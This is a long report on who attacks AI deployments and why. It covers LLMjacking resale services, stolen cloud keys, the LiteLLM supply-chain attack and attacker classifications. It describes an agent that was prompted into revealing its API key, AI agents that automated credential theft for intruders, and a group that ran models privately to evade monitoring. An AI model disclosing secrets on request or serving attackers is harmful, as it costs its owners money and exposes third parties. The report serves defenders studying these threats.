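# Who attacks AI deployments and why: cybercriminals, competitors with inside help, and hacktivists

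## What an AI deployment exposes and who attacks it

An AI deployment is an AI model in use, together with the software, accounts, data and people that keep it running. Examples include a shop's customer-service chatbot and the coding assistant that a software firm gives its engineers. A threat actor is a person or group that carries out or attempts attacks. Apart from government spies, the threat actors who attack AI deployments fall into three groups. Cybercriminals want money, competitors want know-how and sometimes get it with help from insiders, and hacktivists attack computer systems for a declared political or social cause.

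Attackers seldom target the model itself. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a recurring report on attacks that involve AI, describes frontier models (the most capable of their day) as highly resilient to direct attack, and the software that connects them to other systems as the weak spot. Google sells a frontier model, so it has an interest in calling such models resilient, but the break-ins its investigators handled are consistent with the finding. When criminals stole access to AI models, they most often got in with a stolen cloud credential (a password, access key or other proof of identity), according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026).

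### One request, from the user to the cloud account

When a customer asks a retailer's chatbot where her parcel is, her question goes first to the application, a program the retailer wrote or bought. The application puts the retailer's instructions, called a prompt, in front of the question, looks up the order in a database, and usually saves the exchange. An intruder who breaks into the application gets the stored conversations, including whatever customers typed, and the prompts, which the company may have spent months refining.

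Attackers can sometimes get a credential just by asking an AI agent for it. Someone found an exposed dashboard for AI agents at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and prompted an agent to reveal its API key, a secret string that lets a program use a paid service at the owner's expense. The attacker used the key for about three weeks and consumed credits that METR valued at about $600,000, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*.

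Many companies put a model gateway between their applications and the models. A gateway passes requests to several AI providers and holds the keys to all of them, so one break-in can expose every key. In March 2026 a criminal group used LiteLLM, a popular gateway, for a supply-chain attack, in which attackers plant malicious code in software that their targets then install.

The gateway sends the question to the model provider, which charges by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Criminals with a valid key can run models on the victim's account, often to resell the access. This is called LLMjacking, and it has run up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. An attacker who wants to disrupt the service can flood the provider with traffic from many machines (a DDoS attack) until it fails for ordinary users and for every chatbot that depends on it.

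The retailer's side of the system all runs on a cloud account, which provides rented computers, storage and databases. This account is the worst thing to lose. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約*, a Japanese trade article on Google's findings, describes one intrusion. A developer had accidentally exposed an access token for GitHub, the code-hosting site. The attacker used it to enter the company's cloud environment, switched on a paid Gemini service there, and made their own AI services accessible from outside. They also searched the company's data tables for more credentials, ran a question-answering system over its data, and applied for a larger allowance of graphics processors, all at the company's expense.

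### The pipeline behind the model

A company that trains or adapts its own models has more to protect, including its data suppliers, training data and code. The suppliers are the firms and contractors who collect, clean and label examples. RAND, an American research institute, pointed out in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* that developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. Developers therefore control this data less tightly than their other assets, and an outsider can try to steal it or try data poisoning, which means adding material that damages or changes the model's behaviour. The code includes the developer's own and the many open-source packages it relies on.

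Training produces a file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. RAND chose weights as the asset most worth guarding because they are the product of all the earlier spending. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights needs only the model's design, which may be recoverable from the weights, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The owner also loses control over how the model is used. Many safeguards are built into the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip them out and pass on an unrestricted copy. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, though, which makes them hard to move out of a building unnoticed.

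Staff can also leak the ideas behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Some of these ideas can be explained in a short conversation or glimpsed by a visitor on a screen. This raises concern about insiders, meaning employees, contractors or suppliers who misuse their legitimate access.

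### Criminals, competitors, hacktivists and spies

Criminals mostly make money from AI deployments in the same ways they do from other targets. They sell stolen access and credentials, and they use data extortion, threatening to publish or sell stolen data unless the victim pays.

Competitors mainly attack through an insider or by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers so that it imitates the other's abilities. Any paying customer can attempt distillation. In the February 2026 edition of its tracker, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the state-backed and propaganda groups it follows made no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025, but that private companies and researchers around the world frequently tried to copy them. This suggests that commercial interest drove the copying more than spying did, though some of the researchers may have had no product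 to sell.

Hacktivists announce their motives, but an announcement is easy to fake, and even a sincere activist may steal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacktivist who used stolen API keys to sustain a campaign against several victims.

State spies gather information for a government, are more patient than other attackers, and benefit from staying undetected. National security interviewees told RAND that the great majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. The published record therefore almost certainly undercounts spies relative to extortionists, who have to contact their victims to get paid.

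Spies overlap with the other groups, though. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that criminals and suspected China-linked spies have been running the same open-source attack tools. Spies also steal computing power. According to *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (SiliconANGLE, 2026), Google's analysts suspect UNC6508, an allegedly China-linked group with a record of targeting research institutions, of running AI models inside other people's cloud accounts, where no commercial provider can watch the prompts. Spies take trade secrets too. A Russian espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system, which a rival manufacturer would also have wanted, then spent days working out its design, parts and suppliers.

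### How investigators decide who did it

Threat intelligence is reporting by security teams on who attacks, how and why, based on incidents they investigated or traffic they observed. An attribution is a judgement about who was behind an attack, and careful analysts state how confident they are in it. Its reliability depends a good deal on what the analyst could observe.

An incident responder, such as Google's Mandiant unit, arrives after a break-in and reads the victim's logs and the attacker's leftover files. Responders have the best view of what the attacker took, but they see only victims who noticed something and called for help, and the logs rarely contain the attacker's name. A cloud provider's analysts can connect incidents across thousands of customers, which no single victim could do, but they see much less of what happens on a competitor's platform.

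Staff at an AI laboratory can read what an attacker typed into the model, which may include plans, target lists and complaints about failed attempts. These records are unusually direct evidence of intent, but they end when the attacker moves to another company's model or runs one privately. Attackers also boast. When criminals said they could remotely control the car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, Anthropic reported this as their claim.

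Other researchers set up decoy servers that look like badly secured systems and record attempts to access them. From December 28, 2025, two internet addresses probed more than 73 AI model endpoints on decoys run by the security firm GreyNoise, in 80,469 sessions over eleven days. The visitors asked simple test questions, such as how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", apparently to find out whether a strong model was answering. The newsletter post *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* infers that the scanner was a criminal seeking money, because the scanning was noisy and the same addresses had earlier exploited known software flaws. That is a reasonable guess, but a decoy has nothing worth stealing, so its operator can't observe what the visitor would have done next on a real system.

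Courts produce the strongest evidence. Prosecutors can compel a company to hand over records, and the defence can challenge them. A trial names the accused and often reveals private messages that bear on motive. But trials are slow and miss most attackers, who live beyond the courts' reach, and charges remain allegations until a court has ruled on them.

Most reports never name the attackers, which explains the odd labels. UNC is Mandiant's abbreviation for "uncategorized". Analysts give a new UNC number to a cluster of activity that seems to come from the same people, because the tools, servers or habits match, when they cannot yet tie it to a group they know. UNC6780 is the criminal group that calls itself TeamPCP, which was behind the LiteLLM attack. Anthropic has its own series, GTG, for "Generative Threat Groups". Its analysts call their attribution of the drone-software thieves "consistent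 with" public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state group. That is a weaker claim than saying the thieves are Midnight Blizzard.

A complicated operation against many victims used to suggest a state or a well-funded gang. Anthropic's investigators now say that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack, since AI agents supply much of the labour and expertise that a lone attacker lacks.

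Much threat intelligence comes from companies that sell protection, and Google's tracker has a "Get a Demo" link above its summary. This commercial interest does not make the findings false, but it favours large numbers. Cyble's *AI Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026), from a firm that sells threat monitoring, says that AI-written phishing is 24 to 54 percent more effective than phishing written by people. The same sentence gives click rates of 54 percent for AI-written phishing and 12 percent for the human kind, a difference of four and a half times. AI laboratories also have an interest in showing that their safeguards work. Outsiders can seldom check a figure because reports usually leave victims unnamed, so agreement between two observers with different vantage points is better evidence than a precise figure from either one.

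### MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, runs a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), which gives investigators common names for what attackers do. ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic, the attacker's goal at a given stage, and lists techniques for achieving each goal. For example, Google's analysts file TeamPCP's poisoning of LiteLLM under the tactic "Initial Access" and the technique "AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software". ATLAS also contains countermeasures and case studies.

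The MITRE ATLAS catalogue has grown fast. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 version. The training company EC-Council has since counted 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. This growth does not necessarily mean that attacks have increased. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project with 16 companies, including banks and security vendors, helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

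Since September 2025 each technique has also had a maturity grade. "Feasible" means it has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" means a threat actor has used it in a real incident. The "realized" entries are the place to start when asking who attacks AI deployments, but they describe only methods, so a criminal and a spy who use the same technique get the same entry.

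### RAND's five attacker levels

RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers by their resources into five levels of "operational capacity" (OC). It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and estimates how feasible 38 ways of stealing model weights would be for attackers at each level.

| Level | Roughly comparable to | Time and budget | Typical examples |
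|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual hackers, groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider with good access | Months, up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
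| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, with state resources | A year, up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | The few most important operations of the strongest states |

RAND's OC3 level covers both crime syndicates, which have money but no inside access, and disgruntled researchers, who have access but little money. RAND groups them because defending robustly against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures only partly overlap. The levels don't account for motive, so a criminal gang and a firm engaged in industrial espionage are in the same level. Hacktivists have no level of their own, but given their resources, many would presumably fall in OC1 or OC2.

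RAND has kept these definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted in July 2026 when they extended the framework from weights to know-how. They list 44 attack methods, six of them specific to know-how, such as looking over a researcher's shoulder or approaching former employees. The experts they consulted judged that even OC1 attackers could use several of the methods, such as exploiting exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and tampered open-source software, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

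RAND paired each attacker level with a security level meant to withstand it, and work continues on the highest, security level five. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, concentrates on measures that need years of preparation, such as buildings and hardware, so that laboratories could reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Current best practice at frontier laboratories falls short of level five, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

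The bottom of RAND's scale, an amateur with a few days and $1,000, may need revision sooner. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, an AI coding agent, on hacking exercises that people in an earlier RAND study had struggled with, even with eight hours and a 2025 chatbot. With simple prompts and almost no human help, Claude Code solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The exercises had no active defenders, so the result does not carry over directly to a guarded company. But an amateur with those resources can now attempt much more than in 2024.

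## Criminals who resell stolen access to models

Some criminals steal access to AI models for their own use. Google's analysts call the price of premium models and computing power one of the main barriers to criminals who want to use AI, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Other thieves sell the access, and a trade in it has developed. This theft, known as LLMjacking, resembles cryptojacking, an older crime in which intruders secretly use a victim's computers to mine cryptocurrency. A stolen AI account can produce a six-figure bill within hours, however, whereas mining uses up resources slowly.

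### From Sysdig's first report to Google's

Researchers at the security firm Sysdig coined the word LLMjacking in May 2024, according to the Polish business site Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026). Hackread's *New LLMjacking Attack Lets Hackers Hijack AI Models for Profit* reports that the researchers had found intruders using stolen cloud credentials and weaknesses in outdated software to reach language models hosted by cloud providers.

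At first the intruders used only models that the victim had already enabled. By September 2024 Sysdig had caught them enabling models themselves, CyberInsider reported. On July 11, 2024, Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. Sysdig estimated the cost of an attack using the most expensive models, such as Claude 3 Opus, at over $100,000 a day.

The people who used the models were often not the ones who had broken in. They connected through a reverse proxy, a server between the user and the model that adds a stolen key to each request and hides where the request came from. The program from which these proxies apparently descend dates from April 2023, according to Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys*, and later versions stopped logging prompts, which helped hide what users had done. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer,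 released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and hijackers had stolen access to it the next day. One proxy that Sysdig examined held 55 DeepSeek keys, and its operators could spread the traffic across them so that no single victim noticed an unusual bill.

Dark Reading also describes the users, who gathered on the forum 4chan and the chat service Discord. Some made pornographic images or scripts of varying maliciousness, and others wrote school essays. In Russia, Iran and China, ordinary people used the proxies to get around national bans on ChatGPT.

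In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over one such network, and the court allowed it to seize a website that the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft filed an amended complaint naming four alleged developers, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the network Storm-2139 and divides its members into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the tools. Providers adapted and supplied them, often with several tiers of service and payment. Users then generated images, many of them sexual and showing celebrities who had not consented.

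Microsoft says the members collected credentials that its customers had left exposed in public, used them to log in to the customers' AI accounts, altered what the services would do and resold the access. The *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* relies on American computer-fraud, copyright and trademark law. These are Microsoft's allegations in a civil case, and in February 2025 it was still preparing to refer the matter to criminal investigators.

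The group's reaction supports part of the story. In channels that Microsoft was monitoring, members guessed at the identities of the unnamed defendants and posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame one another. One email described a proxy with more than 3,500 users, whose operators stole keys while pretending that people had donated them. The sender may have wanted to shift blame, so the number is only a rough guide, but the email shows that people close to the group described it as a business in stolen keys.

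On November 2, 2026, Google and its Mandiant unit published *The Rise of LLMJacking*, the next large account of the trade. Mandiant had responded that year to several incidents at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Infosecurity Magazine reported that charges reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the attackers. According to Infor.pl, Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told journalists in Warsaw that his colleagues had seen only a few such incidents at the start of the year but now saw a real ecosystem. Mandiant's caseload doesn't show how many incidents there were in total, but the trade had clearly become more specialised since 2024.

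### How a stolen key becomes a subscription

To get access, some thieves search public code on GitHub for keys that developers have left in it by mistake. Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild*, which tracked leaked Amazon cloud keys, describes a script that tried one less than ten minutes after it was exposed. Other thieves use infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved logins from an infected computer. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* analysed stolen data posted on the messaging service Telegram on August 2, 2026. The data came from 5,871 machines in 162 countries and included thousands of session tokens that still worked. Session tokens keep a user logged in and are unrelated to the text tokens that AI providers bill for. A thief who has one can skip both the password and the second login check.

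Thieves also trick people into handing over access. UNC6993, one of the groups in Google's November report, ran a fake portal for joining a community of AI users. The group asked visitors to paste in data that contained an active access token, according to Help Net Security. It also entered a cloud account through a badly configured service account key, a credential meant for a program instead of a person.

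TeamPCP, the group behind the poisoned LiteLLM packages, collects logins to AI tools and sells them to other criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. Such collections can be large. Help Net Security reports that Google found an unprotected server whose owner was using a dashboard to sort and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services.

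Next the thief checks which keys work. One group that gathered keys from GitHub used each one to send a tiny request that limited the model's reply to a single token. Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients* reports that this was enough to prove the key was valid but too little to set off an alert based on unusual spending. A defender would have a better chance of catching this stage by looking for odd request patterns than by watching the bill.

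In several of Mandiant's incidents, intruders with valid cloud credentials turned on AI services that the victim had left off. A company with a cloud account can therefore get a large bill for language models even if it has never used one. UNC6993 created extra keys, enabled AI services in its victims' cloud projects and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges, according to Google's report as quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. Another attacker signed victims up for pay-as-you-go billing and picked the premium models.

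The *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes one such case, which the security firm CrowdStrike followed in May 2026. The thief had a long-lived access key to a company's cloud account and first tested what the account was allowed to do, without starting anything. The thief then tried to reach the models but failed, partly because nobody at the company had filled in a form that the cloud provider requires, describing the intended use. The thief set up a temporary session with administrator rights, named it to look like an ordinary login, and submitted the form, after which the models responded.

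Intruders also try to keep their access after the victim finds the stolen key. Some created additional accounts, and one disguised its account as an internal tool for reducing cloud bills, Help Net Security reports. Another attacker exploited a flaw in a LiteLLM gateway, unrelated to TeamPCP's poisoned packages, and turned ordinary access keys into administrator credentials.

Services that Google calls LLM Mixers resell the stolen access. A mixer pools stolen keys from many victims, measures how much each customer uses and conceals where the requests come from. When a subscriber asks a question, the mixer forwards it to the model with a victim's key and passes back the answer. The subscriber pays the mixer for this, but the AI provider's bill goes to the victim. In one case, an attacker registered a web domain that resembled the name of one of a company's internal machines and used it to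 route the company's AI access to a resale operation. The operation's customers then used up the company's quota.

The software behind such a service can be legal. Many Chinese resellers of cheap AI access use the open-source programs one-api and new-api, which also have legitimate uses, such as spreading a company's requests across several accounts (Willison 2026, summarizing an investigation by Matt Lenhard). An investigator who finds one of these programs on a server still has to establish where its keys came from.

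The people who break in and the people who resell are often different. In one investigation, Google observed one group compromise the company and collect credentials while a separate group working with it ran the commercial side. This complicates attribution because the victim's logs may contain good evidence about the intruder but almost none about the seller, and the seller's public advertising doesn't show who supplied the keys.

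### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Some resellers look for AI servers that anyone can use, rather than using stolen accounts. In December 2025 and January 2026, the security firm Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy servers, an average of 972 a day. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) trace the campaign to an online marketplace called silver.inc.

Bots search the internet for AI servers that don't require a password. Many run Ollama, a program companies use to run models on their own machines, and others host customer-service chatbots with no limits on who can use them or how much. On average, two to eight hours after a scan, computers linked to the marketplace silver.inc connect to the servers it found. They try made-up API keys, list the available models and assess the quality of the answers. The marketplace offers access to more than 30 AI providers at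 discounts of 40 to 60 percent. It advertises on Discord and Telegram, takes cryptocurrency and PayPal, and rents its servers from a Dutch-based "bulletproof" host, one that tends to ignore complaints about its customers.

Cohen and Fogel identify the operator by the alias "Hecker", because the marketplace's administration page greeted visitors with that name. Silver.inc also shares technical settings with another AI service, which people had publicly accused of DDoS attacks on its competitors. The shared settings are good evidence that the same person or group runs both sites, but not of who they are.

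The connection between the scanning and the shop is less certain. It rests partly on timing, and the researchers allow that silver.inc may simply watch the results of public scans that others run. Silver.inc also accounts for only part of the 35,000 sessions, which measure interest in exposed AI servers generally. By late January, 60 percent of the traffic came from what the researchers believe was a separate actor, looking for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to files, databases and other tools. An open MCP server can lead an intruder into a company's internal systems, so this actor probably wanted more than free AI.

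Pillar, which sells protection against this kind of attack, calls the campaign the first of its kind on public record. That is true only of campaigns that searched for exposed AI servers on a large scale and sold access to them, since Storm-2139 had allegedly been reselling stolen access more than a year earlier. Silver.inc was still in business when Pillar published its findings on January 28, 2026.

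### Why a $60 subscription needs stolen keys

Google reports that the reseller Jet Night charges about $60 a month for an unlimited plan that supposedly includes the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250. Google concludes from the price gap that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys, according to Help Net Security.

A discount of 40 to 76 percent doesn't by itself prove that a reseller uses stolen credentials, because resellers know several other ways to get cheap tokens. Willison lists free trials that they sign up for repeatedly, other companies' support chatbots that will answer any question, stolen credit cards, and payments that they reverse afterwards. Resellers in China, known as "transfer stations", offer Anthropic's Claude models at as little as 10 percent of the official price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese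 grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*, which draws on research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab. Part of that discount comes from stolen credentials, and part from model substitution, in which the customer pays for a strong model and gets the answers of a cheaper one.

| Seller or product | Buyer's price | Comparison | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet Night, unlimited plan | About $60 a month | $100 to $250 a month for a legitimate plan | Help Net Security |
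| silver.inc | 40 to 60 percent below the usual price | Full retail price | Cohen and Fogel |
| Chinese transfer stations, Claude models | As little as 10 percent of the official price | Anthropic's own price | Tom's Hardware |

The volume of traffic is much harder to explain without theft. One threat actor who supplied Jet Night with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours, and the victim's bill came to nearly $1 million, or about $2 a call. Jet Night promises its customers unlimited calls, but at that price a $60 subscription would cover about 30, or one a day.

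An honest operator would have needed about 16,700 subscribers paying $60 each to cover that one bill, which was for eight hours of traffic. The same traffic around the clock would cost about $3 million a day, or $90 million a month, and would require 1.5 million subscribers.

These are rough calculations. The $2 average is high for a chat message and suggests long inputs to expensive models, such as those from coding agents that send a lot of code with every step. The eight hours may also have been unusually busy, and a subscriber who asked only short questions would cost very little. But even if a typical call cost a tenth as much, the subscription would cover only ten calls a day, which a coding agent can make in a few minutes. Criminals would struggle to get half a million calls of this size in one working day by exploiting free trials and support chatbots.

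Jet Night's outages also suggest that it resells stolen access. It has announced several on its Telegram channel, and Google thinks they probably happened because victims discovered the break-ins and revoked their keys. A reseller using its own paid account would not go down when other companies revoked their keys.

By the same numbers, little of the victim's loss reaches the criminals. If Jet Night had, for illustration, 1,000 subscribers, they would bring in $60,000 a month, while one company lost nearly $1 million in a working day. Most of the value goes to subscribers as cheap computing. The AI or cloud provider has to choose between collecting the bill and writing it off.

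Prices for stolen accounts have risen as the trade has grown. The security vendor Rescana reported stolen AI logins and keys on sale for as little as $30 in January 2026, which is a rough minimum. Infor.pl, citing Google Threat Intelligence Group's September tracker, reports that average prices for AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled during 2026. Collier added that criminals pay little for a private person's account and considerably more for a company's, probably because a personal subscription stops working at a fixed limit, while a corporate account often keeps working and charges the company for the extra use.

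Thieves were collecting more credentials at the same time, so the rise in prices suggests that demand grew faster than supply. Prices may also have risen because each account is worth more now that newer models cost more to run and agents use far more tokens than people typing questions.

### Cost Harvesting and CrowdStrike's figures

In the flood that CrowdStrike observed in May 2026, the thief sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or about 1,670 a second. That is nearly a hundred times the average rate in the Jet Night case. The cloud provider's automatic limit on the rate of requests, called throttling, then took effect, and few requests followed. Many of the requests produced errors, so the total overstates how much work the models did. CrowdStrike calls the impact significant but gives no dollar figure.

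Most of the requests varied widely in length and went to many models in many regions, as one would expect if they came from many customers through a proxy. The thief also sent very short messages to one large model in one region, apparently to check that the service was still working. CrowdStrike therefore describes the thief as "likely financially motivated", which is a reasonable conclusion from the traffic, though nobody observed a sale.

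CrowdStrike's hunters classify what they see by the tactics and techniques of MITRE ATLAS. In the year to June 30, 2026, the tactic AI Model Access accounted for 16 percent of the ATLAS techniques they observed. This figure doesn't measure the share of attacks that involved LLMjacking, because a single intrusion can use many techniques and the tactic also covers attackers who use an AI product as a tool. CrowdStrike's map combines attacks on AI systems with attacks that only use AI. CrowdStrike (2026) reports a 171 percent rise in cloud-focused activity by criminals, which includes credential theft, cryptocurrency mining and the theft of digital money as well as LLM abuse.

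A further 8 percent of the observed techniques belonged to the tactic Impact, which covers damage to an organisation's AI systems and data. The most common of these was Cost Harvesting, in which an attacker pushes a victim's AI service beyond normal use to raise the victim's costs. In its pure form, the attack has no other purpose. Someone with a grudge could seriously harm a small company this way without stealing or breaking anything.

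CrowdStrike illustrates the category with LLMjacking, and Cohen and Fogel also place silver.inc's activity in it. The label describes what happens to the victim but fits the resellers' motives badly, because a reseller wants the stolen key to last. The proxy operators of 2025 spread their traffic over dozens or hundreds of credentials to keep bills low. Jet Night's supplier was far less careful, but that does not mean the supplier wanted to run up a victim's bill.

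The motive is harder to determine in one of Google's cases. To get around rate limits, an attacker kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts while watching the cloud provider's billing page "to monitor financial impact", as quoted by TechRadar. A saboteur would watch billing to measure the damage, but a reseller would also watch it to judge how soon the victim was likely to notice. The attacker was running large volumes through premium models, which is compatible with either motive. Without evidence of customers or a message from the attacker, an investigator should leave the question open. The published incidents from 2024 to 2026 contain plenty of evidence of resale and no clear case of an attacker who only wanted to hurt the victim.

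### Attackers who keep the capacity for themselves

Buyers of stolen access mostly want a lower price or access they can't otherwise get. Subscribers to underground services like Jet Night probably know that the price is suspicious. The Chinese transfer stations operate openly on the shopping site Taobao, and some of their customers may believe they are getting a legitimate discount. These customers can become victims too, because the operators collect their prompts and the models' answers and sell them as AI training data.

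Other attackers take over computing capacity for their own use. In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant investigated an intruder who had broken into a company's cloud account and set up a team of AI agents there. Using a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions, the intruder planned, built and carried out an attack that stole thousands of credentials from other organisations in less than six hours. The agents searched for weaknesses, fixed their own errors and switched between internet addresses without help. Help Net Security reports that the attack traffic came from the hacked company's legitimate addresses, which made it look more trustworthy to its targets. Mandiant suspects a financial motive.

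Another attacker described by Google installed public relay servers and AI agents in a victim's environment and presented several companies' models to outsiders under a single brand name, D1337-KAIROS. TechRadar adds that the same attacker planted a hidden program that used a language model to work out how to carry out its instructions, then ran the resulting commands on the victim's machine. The attacker was apparently both offering model access and using models to control the intrusion, so reselling and private use can overlap.

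Attackers also target companies that run their own models. Le Café du Geek's *LLMjacking* reports that Google has described scripts that find exposed Ollama servers and install a model of the attacker's choice on them. The company then pays to host the attacker's model. These cases may involve no stolen key or token charges, only a higher load than expected on the company's machines.

Some attackers break in through AI software for reasons unrelated to AI. In one case of ordinary cryptojacking, CrowdStrike saw an attacker exploit a flaw in a customer's AI-related server software to install a program that mines cryptocurrency, then delete the folder used for the installation. Google expects criminals to prefer LLMjacking to cryptojacking from now on, because mixers turn stolen access into money faster.

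UNC6508, the China-linked group that Google suspects of running AI models in compromised cloud accounts, has different motives. Google traced the group's attacks on North American research organisations back to 2023, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*. The group repeatedly attacked REDCap, a system for managing medical and scientific research data, and in one case installed custom malware that collected logins and survived software upgrades. Some of the break-ins went unnoticed for more than a year. The group used stolen credentials to get into an administrator's account and set up mail rules that quietly forwarded selected messages. It has also targeted unpublished AI research.

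The price of tokens probably matters little to a group like this. UNC6508 uses open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run them. Google has shut down the accounts of Chinese spies who tried to build attack tools with Gemini, but it cannot shut down an open-weight model running on a hijacked machine, where only the victim's own security staff can notice it. Techzine reports that the group uses these models to evade commercial monitoring. That motive fits the group's record of long, quiet intrusions, but there is less evidence about its use of models than about its earlier thefts.

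### What ended the charges and what only limited them

In the Google cases, the charges ended when the victim revoked the attacker's access. Revoking access worked better for protecting the individual company than for stopping the trade, since Jet Night came back after its outages, presumably with other people's keys. The company also had to revoke all of the attacker's access, because an intruder who has created extra accounts or has several keys can still get in after the company cancels the one it knows about.

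Throttling limited the worst part of CrowdStrike's case to two minutes and may have saved the victim a great deal of money. But the stolen credentials still worked, and a small number of requests continued. The attacker who created and deleted service accounts got around such limits entirely. Spending alerts only notify the company, so the loss still depends on how fast someone reacts. In the Jet Night case, the bill grew by about $2,000 a minute, so an alert during the night could have come too late.

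Switching off AI services gave no protection by itself, because attackers with enough permissions switched them on. Google recommends removing the permission to do this from accounts that don't need it and treating any unauthorised activation as a serious security incident. The May 2026 intrusion suggests that removing the permission would help, because the thief ran into an error message and probably could not have got past it from an account without permission to complete the form. Google also advises companies to replace keys regularly and to issue separate keys for different models, so that the key for a simple tool does not give access to the most expensive models.

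Infor.pl reports that Collier put particular emphasis on login checks that use a physical security key. These stop a lot of phishing but do less against infostealers, which copy the session token after the user has logged in. For companies that run their own AI servers, the most useful measure is to require a login, which Cohen and Fogel say removes the opportunistic attacks that services like silver.inc depend on.

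Action against the sellers has had mixed results. Microsoft said that seizing the Storm-2139 website disrupted the group and turned its members against one another, but added that no disruption is complete in one day. The trade has grown since then, which suggests that the seizure did little to deter other sellers.

None of these measures cancels charges that have already accrued. In *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, Maruccia describes the case of three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month on AI. In February 2026 someone used their key to run up $82,314 on Google's Gemini models in two days. The developers deleted their keys, disabled the service and turned on two-factor login. They said Google offered no relief when they asked for it, and that even a third of the bill could bankrupt them. A Google representative said customers are responsible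 for securing their own credentials. The account is based on a Reddit post by one of the developers, and they dispute suggestions that they had published the key.

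## TeamPCP and the poisoned LiteLLM packages

Thieves who resell model access mostly collect keys from one company at a time, but TeamPCP, which Google calls UNC6780, used supply-chain attacks to collect them from many companies at once. Its March 2026 attack on LiteLLM was part of a series of connected attacks that had started at a different company almost a month before.

The group's earlier attacks were cruder. *Unmasking TeamPCP, King of Software Supply Chain Attacks*, by the Canadian threat intelligence firm Flare, describes an automated scanner that swept the internet for servers with unprotected management interfaces. Each hijacked server then scanned for more victims, and Flare recorded 185 break-ins on its own decoys in one phase. The group made little money from mining cryptocurrency on these machines and more from renting them out as proxies, and it also leaked or sold stolen data.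 In December 2025 it attacked websites built with Next.js, a popular web framework, and claimed on its own dashboard to have compromised more than 59,000 servers in under 48 hours. Early in 2026 it began attacking tools that software developers trust.

### What LiteLLM does and what it holds

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway made by BerriAI. It lets developers use one request format for more than 100 models, where they would normally need separate code for each provider. Developers download it more than 95 million times a month, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. Some add it to their own programs as a package, and others run it as a server that handles AI requests for a whole company.

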